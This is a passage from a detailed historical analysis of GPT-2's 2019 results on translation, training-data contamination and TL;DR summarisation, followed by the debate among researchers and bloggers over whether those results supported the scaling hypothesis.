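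The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a human translation, again with a maximum of 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several earlier systems that had learned without translated examples, but the best system of that kind scored 33.5. The difference between the two directions makes sense because GPT-2 had seen a great deal of English and very little French, so it could build fluent English around the French words it recognised. That fluency could mislead readers about the translation's accuracy. Where one French sentence said that a free hernia operation would let a man work again, GPT-2 wrote that it "would not allow him to travel".

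GPT-2 also produced rudimentary summaries when "TL;DR:" followed an article. Overall, the paper called its zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice.

"Zero-shot" had a looser meaning here than in the later usage of Brown and colleagues. The translation prompt contained example pairs, each an English sentence, an equals sign and a French sentence, and the Natural Questions prompt contained example questions with their answers. Both would count as few-shot under the later definition. CoQA is a borderline case, since the earlier turns of a conversation also show what an answer looks like.

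The paper gives no translation scores without the example pairs, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 could recognise a request for a translation from an instruction alone. Its ability to translate must still have come mostly from WebText, because a few pairs in a prompt can't teach a model French.

### Whether the gains were log-linear

For the scaling hypothesis, the most important claim in the paper is that larger models improved "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". Log-linear means that each doubling of the size adds the same number of points:

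score = a + b × log(parameters)

The published scores fit this only loosely. On LAMBADA, accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling between the two smallest models, 4 between the middle two and 3 between the two largest. On common nouns in the Children's Book Test, the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest, although there was little room to improve because people reach only 96%. WikiText-103 fits better, since each doubling cut the loss by 0.33 bits per word at first, then by 0.23 and then by 0.33 again.

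"Larger was nearly always better" would have been a safer summary than "log-linear". Four points are too few to distinguish a straight line from a curve that is starting to flatten, and accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line because it can't exceed 100%. Radford and colleagues didn't fit a line or report repeated training runs, so nobody can tell how much of the dip on common nouns was chance. They described their trends as "much noisier across tasks" than those in the 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu.

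Even so, the comparison was cleaner than anything in the papers on the sentiment neuron and GPT-1. All four models had the same training text and essentially the same architecture, so the differences between their results came from size and the extra compute that a larger model uses on each token. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what the text and the architecture contributed. The researchers argued that the text had to be large and varied, but they didn't train a model of GPT-2's size on narrower text or on a fraction of WebText, and they didn't try a rival architecture.

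A later comparison suggests that training text and methods matter a good deal. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy can now beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests for about $73. Faster chips explain part of this 600-fold saving, and better text and training methods explain some of it.

In its announcement, OpenAI predicted that more compute and data should further improve performance on these tasks, since they are part of general language modelling. The prediction didn't say by how much, so almost any improvement in a later model would have agreed with it. The researchers also wrote that GPT-2's ability to translate surprised them.

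### Test questions in the training text

GPT-2 was trained on WebText, a collection of 8 million web pages that might have contained the test questions. To check, Radford and colleagues searched WebText for eight-word sequences from the test sets. Across six common language modelling datasets, an average of 3.2% of the test sequences also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% in the datasets' own training sets.

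Overlap with WebText seems to have had little effect on the scores. When the researchers dropped every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ten Winograd problems overlapped, but only one appeared in a context that gave away the answer. About 15% of CoQA's news passages were in WebText, which may have raised the overall score by as much as one point, though CoQA's questions came out too late to be in WebText. *The Jungle Book*, part of the Children's Book Test, was also in WebText, so the researchers reported scores for that test on a different portion of the data.

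GPT-2 memorised some text. Given the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText, it recited the speech. But it predicted unseen pages about as well as the pages it had trained on, which suggests that it did not work mainly by recall. The check for test text in the training data searched for eight-word matches, so it puts an upper limit on word-for-word copying but not on other leaks, such as paraphrases.

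### Where the French came from

A subtler objection is that the training text included examples of the tasks, even if it did not include the test questions. Radford and colleagues themselves explained the model's abilities by such demonstrations. If GPT-2 translates because WebText contains translations, the result is evidence that a large model can learn from scattered examples, but not that it can do tasks absent from its data.

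Translation is a good case for studying this because software can search for foreign text. OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText, and a language detector then found only 10 megabytes of French, about one part in 4,000. Earlier unsupervised translation systems typically used about 500 times as much. But filtering out French pages leaves French phrases on English pages, and the demonstrations printed in the paper are phrases of this kind.

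In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText. They estimated that it contained 6.4 billion English tokens and 18.6 million non-English tokens, including 2.5 million in French. Of 200 lines that their software had marked as non-English, 175 were wholly in another language, four mixed English with another language, and two contained translations. They didn't test GPT-2, but they found that RoBERTa, which was trained partly on OpenWebText, tended to label parts of speech in a foreign language more accurately when its training text contained more of that language. They concluded that such transfer between languages is not zero-shot.

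A correlation like this can't show that translations in the data cause the ability to translate. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) tested for causation by removing the translations. They first searched the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences across 44 languages, although only 0.34% of the passages contained one. These pairs were natural demonstrations of the kind OpenAI had conjectured, and some carried labels such as "French:", the format that researchers were using in their prompts.

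They then trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. The models were tested on translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt. Removing the passages cut the average score of a one-billion-parameter model, somewhat smaller than GPT-2, from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU, but that of an 8-billion-parameter model only from 24.0 to 22.2. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on supposedly English-only text still scored 17.3, though some foreign text had probably got through the filters. In these experiments, the larger model depended less on explicit demonstrations and made better use of weaker clues, which is a point in favour of scale.

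Two later studies also trained models from scratch. *Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) found that models trained without added translations were more likely to translate a word correctly if their training text contained bilingual clues to its meaning. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to GPT-2's circumstances, with models of 1.35 billion parameters and French and English test sentences from the same 2014 competition. The researchers removed every document they could identify that contained both languages, about 2% of the text, and the score for translating French into English fell from 28.6 to 15.3. When they put back only the documents with direct translations, about a seventh of what they had removed, the score rose to 28.8. Many of the restored documents came from thesis abstracts,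 dictionaries and holiday rental listings.

Half of the training text in that experiment was French, so the models could learn French thoroughly without any translations. GPT-2 had only 10 megabytes of French and probably depended more on translated phrases. The finding may not extend to other tasks, because scores on commonsense reasoning and reading tests hardly changed when Shao and colleagues removed the mixed documents. Removing translations leaves any demonstrations of question answering in place, so a separate experiment would be needed to test whether GPT-2's results on CoQA and Natural Questions depended on such demonstrations.

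## Summarisation and the “TL;DR:” prompt

GPT-2 was poor at summarising news. On the standard measure, it barely beat a method that picks three sentences from the article at random. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to respond to the cue "TL;DR:" after an article, but its score fell by about 30% when the researchers left the cue out.

### The experiment

Radford and colleagues used the CNN and Daily Mail dataset, a large collection of news articles with short summaries. They added "TL;DR:" to the end of each article and had GPT-2 generate 100 more tokens. Each token was picked at random from the two most probable, a method called top-k sampling with k = 2, which led to less repetition and less copying from the article than always taking the most probable token. They used the first three sentences of the generated text as the summary.

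"TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read". People who write long posts online put it before a summary of a sentence or two. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) drew on a collection of about 3 million Reddit posts that their writers had summarised in this way. A model trained on such text can lower its loss by predicting a short restatement after "TL;DR". GPT-2's training data, WebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, so its examples probably came more from blogs and forums than from Reddit itself. The GPT-2 paper doesn't report how often the string occurs in WebText.

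The paper includes three of the summaries. One, about a replica of a prehistoric cave in France, reads quite well. In another, about private submarines, GPT-2 wrote that a submarine is good for "diving, snorkelling and even snorkel diving". The third article is about a woman whose family fled the bombing in Yemen, but GPT-2 wrote three general sentences about the war and didn't mention her. Radford and colleagues noted that GPT-2 often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt.

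### How ROUGE scores a summary

The usual measure for this task is ROUGE, which compares the wording of a summary with that of a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share and ROUGE-2 the pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each version gives a score out of 100:

score = 100 × 2 × shared items / (items in the summary + items in the reference)

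Suppose the reference is "The storm closed two airports", and a system writes "Two airports closed after the storm". All five reference words appear in the six-word summary, so ROUGE-1 is 100 × 10/11, or 90.9. Only two pairs match, "two airports" and "the storm", out of five pairs in the summary and four in the reference, so ROUGE-2 is 44.4. The longest sequence in the same order has two words, which makes ROUGE-L 36.4. A second system writes something false but similar in wording:

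| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two airports closed after the storm | 90.9 | 44.4 | 36.4 | 57.2 |
| The storm closed two schools | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 78.3 |

The false summary wins easily. Over thousands of articles such accidents partly cancel out, but ROUGE still rewards similar wording and doesn't check facts.

### Weak summaries and a cue that worked

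The results on the CNN and Daily Mail test articles were:

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system at the time | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 | 31.55 |
| An older neural network trained on the task | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 23.99 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 | 21.40 |
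| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the cue | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 | 15.03 |

Copying an article's first three sentences is hard to beat because reporters put the main facts at the top. GPT-2 scored ten points below that baseline. It beat randomly chosen sentences by only 0.42 points on average and scored below them on ROUGE-2. Sentences copied from the article have an advantage on ROUGE-2 because the reference summaries reuse many of the article's phrases. But the older neural network also wrote its own sentences and scored 11.81 on that metric, so paraphrasing can't fully explain GPT-2's low score. Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance on this task "only rudimentary".

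The cue had a much larger effect, 6.4 points on average. Radford and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary language can trigger a particular behaviour in a language model.

This could impress someone who already believed in scaling. *Repurposing Decoder-Transformer Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (de Oliveira and Láinez Rodrigo, 2019) describes how researchers often gave their summarisers special parts, such as a mechanism for copying words from the article and another for avoiding repetition. They then trained these systems on the dataset's 287,000 or so pairs of articles and summaries. GPT-2 had neither the special parts nor this training. Its researchers conjectured that web text teaches a model tasks. If it does, prompts should elicit some of those tasks, and "TL;DR:" did elicit summarisation, although weakly.

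A sceptic could reply that the experiment did not control for the wording of the cue. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2 presumably continued the news story with new material, which lowers ROUGE. Any phrase that made it go back over the article would have raised the score, because it would have repeated names and phrases from the article. Three random sentences from the article score 20.98, so GPT-2's 21.40 with the cue is about what one would expect from a model that restates parts of an article with little ability to pick the important ones. The cue clearly changed what GPT-2 did, but "summarising" may overstate what it did.

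### What size contributed

Neither result isolates the effect of scale. The test of the cue compares the same model with and without it, and the other systems differ from that model in design, training and size. Radford and colleagues plotted summarisation scores for all four of their models but listed numerical scores only for the largest.

Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, discussed that plot in a recorded lecture in August 2020 (Brown, 2020, *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*). He joked that GPT-2 had been compared with the "cutting-edge technique" of picking three random sentences. He recalled Alec Radford saying that he had struggled to write the GPT-2 paper. Brown explained that Radford loves getting the best possible performance out of a system, and GPT-2 was "just really terrible" at these tasks. Brown thought the point of the paper was that the scores were "going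 up and to the right" as the models grew. He described this as a rough prediction without a lot of evidence behind it.

This is a second-hand memory from 18 months later, when Brown already knew how GPT-3 had turned out, so it may make the 2019 paper sound more like a forecast than it was. The weak numbers are reported in the paper itself.

In another OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the same cue with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is half the size of the full model. On the same test articles, its average ROUGE was 20.63, less than a point below the full model's, and its ROUGE-2 was 8.32, very slightly higher than the full model's. The comparison is rough because they cut each article to 500 tokens and sampled differently, but it gives no sign that the last doubling in size improved summaries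 much.

### Small models with training on the task

Two other studies from 2019 fine-tuned smaller models on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. *Sample Efficient Text Summarization Using a Single Pre-Trained Transformer* (2019) describes a model that was pretrained on Wikipedia and has 135 million parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-2's size. After fine-tuning, it averaged about 31.4 on ROUGE, ten points more than GPT-2 with the “TL;DR:” prompt. When fine-tuned on only 1% of the training pairs, fewer than 3,000 examples, it reached a ROUGE-2 of 13.1, compared with GPT-2's 8.27. The same network without pretraining averaged about 29.5 after training on the full set of pairs.

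De Oliveira and Láinez Rodrigo fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. It scored 40.70 on ROUGE-1, compared with 29.34 for the largest model using the prompt, and also scored higher on the other two versions of ROUGE. This is the closer comparison, because both models had the same pretraining text. Fine-tuning on labelled examples improved the scores much more than a thirteenfold increase in size did.

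These studies show that a researcher who only wanted good summaries in 2019 had little to gain from a bigger model and a clever prompt. They do not refute the scaling hypothesis, whose supporters could answer that a large model with fine-tuning would do better still.

### Training on people's preferences

A model fine-tuned on reference summaries learns to imitate them, including the bad ones. Ziegler and colleagues tried instead to train a model directly on what people prefer. Their method had three steps:

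1. The model wrote four summaries of an article, and a paid labeller chose the best one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices.
3. The language model practised writing summaries, and the training procedure adjusted it to earn a higher reward.

The reward in the last step was

reward = predicted preference − β × log(π / ρ)

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to its summary, and ρ is the probability that the original model would have given it. The second term penalises the model for drifting far from ordinary language, and β sets the size of the penalty.

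Labellers preferred the news summaries of the model trained on 60,000 human judgements to those of the model without that training for 91% of articles, and to the reference summaries for 84%. This was less impressive than it sounds because the model had become what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier", with 98% of the sentences in its news summaries copied whole from the article. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and some labellers seem to have checked for copying as a shortcut. Labellers still preferred the article's first three sentences to the model's output, by 60% to 40%.

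The researchers also checked by hand whether summaries of 30 news articles made only claims that the articles supported. Six of GPT-2's 30 summaries passed with the bare cue, 19 after supervised fine-tuning, and 29 after training on preferences. The score of 6 out of 30 is probably the most damaging figure for the "TL;DR:" result, and it cannot be inferred from the ROUGE scores.

Stiennon and colleagues tried again in 2020 with larger models in the style of GPT-3. The team still included Radford and Dario Amodei. They switched from news to Reddit posts, where copying the opening sentences works badly, and trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit posters' own in 61% of comparisons. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times as large in 43%.

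Larger models still did better when the training method was the same. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters outperformed the smaller one. Its summaries beat the Reddit authors' own about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for the model's summaries being longer. Larger reward models also predicted human choices better. Each doubling in size raised their accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for each doubling of the number of judgements.

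The comparison between methods wasn't quite even. Collecting the feedback took thousands of hours of labellers' time, so Stiennon and colleagues could not also have people write an equivalent set of high-quality summaries to train the supervised models on. Training on such summaries might have closed part of the gap.

They also compared ROUGE scores with their labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. The two matched about 57% of the time when both summaries came from supervised models, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from the feedback-trained model.

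### Summaries after GPT-3

The GPT-3 paper did little to test GPT-2's rough prediction on summarisation. Brown and colleagues divided their results into nine groups of tasks, including translation, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, but none for summarisation. OpenAI returned to the "TL;DR:" prompt in 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on its InstructGPT models, used it on 2,354 CNN and Daily Mail articles and scored the output with ROUGE-L.

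InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning, or further training on many tasks phrased as requests. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a 175-billion-parameter model of this kind with two models trained on standard summarisation datasets. Three people judged the summaries of each of 200 recent articles, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC. A majority of judges ranked GPT-3's summary first for 58% of the CNN articles, compared with 36% for BRIO, the strongest fine-tuned system, and 8% for T0. The judges' preferences varied a lot, and all three chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

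The order was reversed on ROUGE. GPT-3 scored 24.7 ROUGE-L on the older CNN test articles, and BRIO scored 31.4. GPT-3 even scored below the published figures for copying the first three sentences of an article. This was partly because the reference summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail data are bullet points from the websites, and GPT-3 had not learned to imitate their style.

ROUGE may also have slightly underrated GPT-2's summaries, but the hand check by Ziegler and colleagues suggests that most of them were wrong. ROUGE is less misleading when used to compare similar systems. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that, on these articles, a difference of more than 5 points in ROUGE-L between two large language models usually matched a difference in human ratings. Adding "TL;DR:" had raised GPT-2's ROUGE-L by 7.1 points, so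 the cue probably did improve its summaries.

Zhang and colleagues studied why models had become good at summarising by asking people to rate summaries from ten models. For GPT-3, they compared three sizes with and without instruction tuning. The table gives the results for CNN and Daily Mail articles with no examples in the prompt. Coherence and relevance are rated from 1 to 5, and "faithful" is the share of summaries that raters judged true to the article.

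| Model | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 29% | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 29% | 1.77 | 1.93 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Instruction-tuned, 350 million | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruction-tuned, 6.7 billion | 97% | 4.24 | 4.59 |
| Instruction-tuned, 175 billion | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |

The smallest tuned model beat the largest untuned one on every measure, although it was 500 times smaller. Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to summarising without examples. They had to infer the sizes of the tuned models from OpenAI's names for them, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

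Their conclusion is a little stronger than their results support. Size had a large effect: without tuning, going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters raised the faithful share from 29% to 76%. Examples in the prompt also provided much of the benefit of tuning. With five solved examples, the untuned 175-billion-parameter model's relevance rose from 3.50 to 4.34, and the smallest model's from 1.84 to 3.85. The untuned models could evidently summarise better than they did when given only an instruction. In one case the largest wrote a summary and then added "What is the main idea of the article?", as if it were writing a school worksheet. Tuning seems to have taught the models to recognise a request, and "TL;DR:" had served roughly the same purpose for GPT-2.

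Tuned models also did better against human writers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human ones 19% of the time and InstructGPT's 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on only 100 samples of written feedback, they preferred the model's summaries 51% of the time. Zhang and colleagues hired freelancers to write better summaries than the websites' bullet points, and raters judged the best model's summaries about as good as the freelancers'.

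By early 2025, summarising news well no longer required a very large model. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 general-purpose models with fewer than 4 billion parameters on 2,000 articles. The best two, Phi-3-Mini and a tuned version of Llama 3.2, have 3.8 and 3.2 billion parameters, a little over twice as many as GPT-2. Xu and colleagues found that these two wrote summaries comparable to those of models with 70 billion parameters. They measured quality mainly by similarity in meaning to summaries written by two of the larger models, so the test could show that a small model matched the larger ones but not that it surpassed them.

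They also found that instruction tuning mattered less than Zhang and colleagues had thought. It helped the Llama 3.2 models a lot but made hardly any difference to the Qwen2 and InternLM2 families. Differences in pretraining may matter more. GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021 with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 58.3 out of 100 for similarity to the larger models' summaries, while the untuned version of InternLM2, from 2024 and with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 67.8.

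## How researchers read GPT-2 in 2019

Hardly anyone disputed GPT-2's test scores in 2019, but people disagreed about whether the results were evidence of what much larger models could do. The strongest claims about this came from outside OpenAI.

### What OpenAI claimed

In its announcement, OpenAI called GPT-2's reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation "rudimentary". In the paper, Radford and colleagues described the zero-shot performance as "suggestive as a research result" but ruled out practical use. They wanted to move from narrow experts towards "competent generalists". OpenAI did not claim in either document that GPT-2 was a form of general intelligence, or that a larger language model would become one. It expected uses such as writing assistants, better dialogue systems and speech recognition.

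The announcement also listed failures. GPT-2 repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its samples were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical ones.

At least one of the researchers who built GPT-2 treated the central question about scaling as open. Jeffrey Wu told VentureBeat at the launch that the performance curve might start "leveling out", in which case the field would need new research advances, or that more scale might keep bringing gains. He said the team was still working on that question.

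Outsiders could not investigate GPT-2 properly for months because OpenAI released only the smallest of the four models in February, citing the risk of misuse, and held back the largest until November. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big, bad text generator?* quotes the language researcher Matt Gardner complaining that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. For most of 2019, the case that model size mattered rested largely on OpenAI's own charts and samples.

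Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, wanted to know how many prompts the team had tried before choosing the ones it showed. Ryan Lowe was a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017. He credited OpenAI with publishing hundreds of unselected samples and stating how many attempts each selected one took, which he had rarely seen in other papers.

### Scott Alexander's case for a step toward general intelligence

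Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the boldest favourable reading. His Slate Star Codex post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, published on 18 February 2019, started from the theory that the brain is a prediction machine. Someone who hears chirping and has the concept "bird" can predict whether the noise will go on and whether a winged animal is nearby, so pressure to predict well produces a model of the world. Alexander thought the same was true of text, and that a system that models language therefore has to model the world as well.

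His evidence included GPT-2's continuation of a sentence about Legolas and Gimli attacking some orcs. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, none of which were in the prompt, and ended the battle with a victory and solemn speeches. The details were badly inconsistent. Gimli was in the thick of the battle but "hadn't taken part in it", and there were sometimes two Rings.

Alexander compared this to a dream and considered several explanations, including some he admitted he didn't understand. The simplest was that keeping characters and settings consistent is the hardest part of prediction, so a weak predictor fails at it first. If that is right, a stronger predictor should make fewer of these mistakes, which is close to a claim about scale.

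Alexander went further in a second essay the next day. It opens with a machine learning researcher's objection, which the SSC Podcast (2019) also carried, that GPT-2 is a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that returns a slurry of the internet. Alexander answered that people do the same thing, only better. In his example, a careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, a more careful one rearranges it, and the most careful keeps only the underlying idea, which people no longer call plagiarism.

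The rest of the argument, excerpted in Alexander (2019), *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*, has two main steps. The first is that GPT-2 had "faculties" nobody had taught it, such as counting from one to five, matching a phrase to its acronym and writing poetry. These arose from word prediction, so reasoning might too. The second is a thought experiment in which a similar system, with almost unlimited training data and compute, is given the prompt "P != NP", a famous conjecture in computer science. The data would include many proofs, and the simplest model that predicts the next step of any proof very well is probably one that mirrors mathematics itself, or the minds of mathematicians. Such a model could then "predict" its way to a proof. Alexander said he was trying to "play down humans" rather than play up GPT-2.

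The first step is a testable claim that larger models should show more untaught skills, although Alexander didn't say which skills or at what size. The second step is harder to use as evidence. Even a very inefficient method might succeed with almost unlimited resources, so the thought experiment can't show how much a model a hundred times larger would improve on GPT-2. The argument also depends on training finding the simplest model that fits the proofs, instead of a patchwork that fits most of them.

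In one of the better replies that month, *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) went slowly through OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The unicorns are named for their "distinctive horn" but have four horns. They may have originated when a human met a unicorn, which is circular. A reader who skims the story misses these mistakes. The essay's title partly supports Alexander's view, since it implies that inattentive people resemble GPT-2, but it also implies that GPT-2 had not matched human concentration. The essay is also a reason to be careful with samples as evidence, because the impression they make depends on how closely people read them.

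On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2* wrote that GPT-2 wasn't important for general intelligence if it couldn't be "radically improved". Alexander's argument depends on such improvement being possible, and in February 2019 the published evidence for that was four points on each of OpenAI's charts.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

A month after GPT-2 came an essay that people now often cite in favour of scaling language models. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had been the most effective "by a large margin". Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. His essay never mentions GPT-2 or language models. It has four examples:

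- In chess, massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, this time with a large contribution from programs that learned by playing against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on even less human knowledge and even more computation.
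- In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers.

The closest Sutton comes to language models is a remark that, after the speech competition, statistics and computation gradually took over natural language processing.

He explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. During a typical project of a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so the obvious way to improve a system is to add human knowledge. This helps in the short term and is satisfying to do, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computation becomes so much cheaper that a general method overtakes the specialised one.

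Sutton's claim is narrower than the scaling hypothesis because he compares two approaches and says which wins in the long run, but doesn't say that any existing method is enough for general intelligence. It is also broader, because he names two methods that benefit from computation, search and learning, whereas GPT-2 used only learning. A reader could accept the whole essay and still expect that next-word prediction would not lead to general intelligence.

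Sutton chose the four examples and did not count every contest between the two approaches. The vision example is also less clear than the others. Sutton writes that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but these are human ideas about images that researchers built in. Sutton himself lists symmetries among the things that researchers should stop trying to build in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied six days later with *A Better Lesson* (2019).

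### "Interesting but not surprising"

Many specialists in language processing were less impressed than the bloggers. The day after the launch, Jeremy Howard described the academic reaction as "largely (but not exclusively) negative" in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Howard, who had helped develop methods for pretraining language models, summarised complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract publicity.

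Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine learning researcher, called GPT-2's results "interesting but not surprising" on the blog Approximately Correct. Google's BERT and ELMo, another system, had already made large language models the field's main focus, and a Google music project had shown that a transformer could stay coherent over a long piece. Lipton thought GPT-2 was good work, but that any of dozens of laboratories might have taken a similar step within a month or two. He objected more strongly to the press campaign, in which major news stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's announcement.

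The complaint about publicity has little bearing on scaling, though it may be fair, because an overpublicised result can still be good evidence. The charge that the result was "not surprising" is more relevant, because a result that everyone expected should not change anyone's beliefs.

Lowe had a good answer to this criticism. He agreed that GPT-2 contained no new algorithm and that OpenAI was "just scaling up". But he had worked on dialogue systems, and remembered searching a model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He wrote that a colleague shown the unicorn story the day before the announcement would not have believed that a machine wrote it. He thought it was easy to say afterwards that more data and compute obviously give better models. A commenter on Lipton's post similarly suggested that specialists who follow every small advance can lose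 sight of how far the field has come in five years.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader concluded that better language models needed no new architectures or theories, just more parameters. Another replied that people had known for at least two decades that more data helps, and that the transformer, which GPT-2 depended on, was itself a recent invention. The reply's second point is stronger, because GPT-2 was evidence that a good architecture improves with size but left open how often researchers would need a new one.

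The first part is too vague to be much of an objection. Sceptics and enthusiasts could agree that more data helps and still expect very different amounts of improvement from a hundredfold increase in data. It was also not obvious that size would always help. In 2019, van Schijndel and colleagues found that their networks stopped getting better at grammar beyond a fairly modest width.

Participants in the same discussion also considered how much text GPT-2 needed. A person who read 219 pages a day for 20 years would read about 4 gigabytes, a tenth of GPT-2's training text. One answer was that children also see, hear and touch the world and have years of schooling. But people who are deaf and blind receive far less information and still learn to reason. The comparison suggests that GPT-2 learned less efficiently than people do, but it doesn't rule out that a model could reach similar abilities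 with more text.

Some critics suspected that GPT-2 was memorising templates and repeating them. Lowe pointed to a test in the paper's appendix, which showed that GPT-2's samples overlapped less with its training data than human-written pages from outside that data did. That makes large-scale copying unlikely, though this check, like the one for test questions, could miss paraphrases.

### Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun

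Gary Marcus gave the most detailed sceptical reading in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He treated GPT-2 as an experiment in the old dispute between empiricists and nativists. Empiricists such as John Locke held that nearly all knowledge comes from experience. Nativists, including Marcus, think that minds start with structure, such as ways of representing objects, space, time and causes. GPT-2 had almost no built-in structure of this kind, not even the categories of noun and verb, and it had learned from an enormous amount of text. Marcus reasoned that it should do well if empiricism was right.

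Marcus credited GPT-2 with writing sentences that were almost always grammatical, usually keeping to its topic and characters, and handling typing errors well. It was much worse at keeping track of what was happening. When Marcus described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he described four plates with one cookie each, it gave the total as 24 cookies. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented in December 2019.

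He also gave it sentences of the form "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", and recorded the first language in each continuation:

| Place | GPT-2's continuation |
|---|---|
| Athens | Greek |
| Rome | Italian |
| Rio de Janeiro | Portuguese |
| Shanghai | Mandarin |
| Figueres (Spain) | Spanish |
| Mykonos (Greece) | Creole |
| Cleveland | Spanish |
| Trenton | Spanish |
| Hamburg | English |

Marcus counted the last four as failures. "Creole" is clearly a bad answer for Mykonos, but the other three are debatable. Somebody from Cleveland has little reason to mention speaking fluent English, so "Spanish" may be a reasonable guess at what they would write. Marcus chose the last five places because the training text presumably contains less about them. If that is why GPT-2 did worse on them, more text might help, as a proponent of scaling would predict.

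Marcus concluded that GPT-2 was a "monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" and that "so far it has failed". The errors were real, and his tests exposed a weakness that record scores on standard benchmarks had not made obvious. But Locke's hypothesis doesn't specify a model size, so one model's failure could mean either that the approach was wrong or that the model was too small. Anyone could have asked all four sizes of GPT-2 the same questions and looked for a trend, since all were public by then, but Marcus didn't report such a comparison. He recommended "investing in different approaches", which would have been the right advice only if larger models did no better or improved too slowly to matter.

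Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had replied when Marcus first posted the number errors in October 2019. According to Marcus, LeCun dismissed them as a problem only with numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus answered with similar mistakes about animals, objects and places. That seems a fair reply, since mistakes about where things are show a problem beyond arithmetic.

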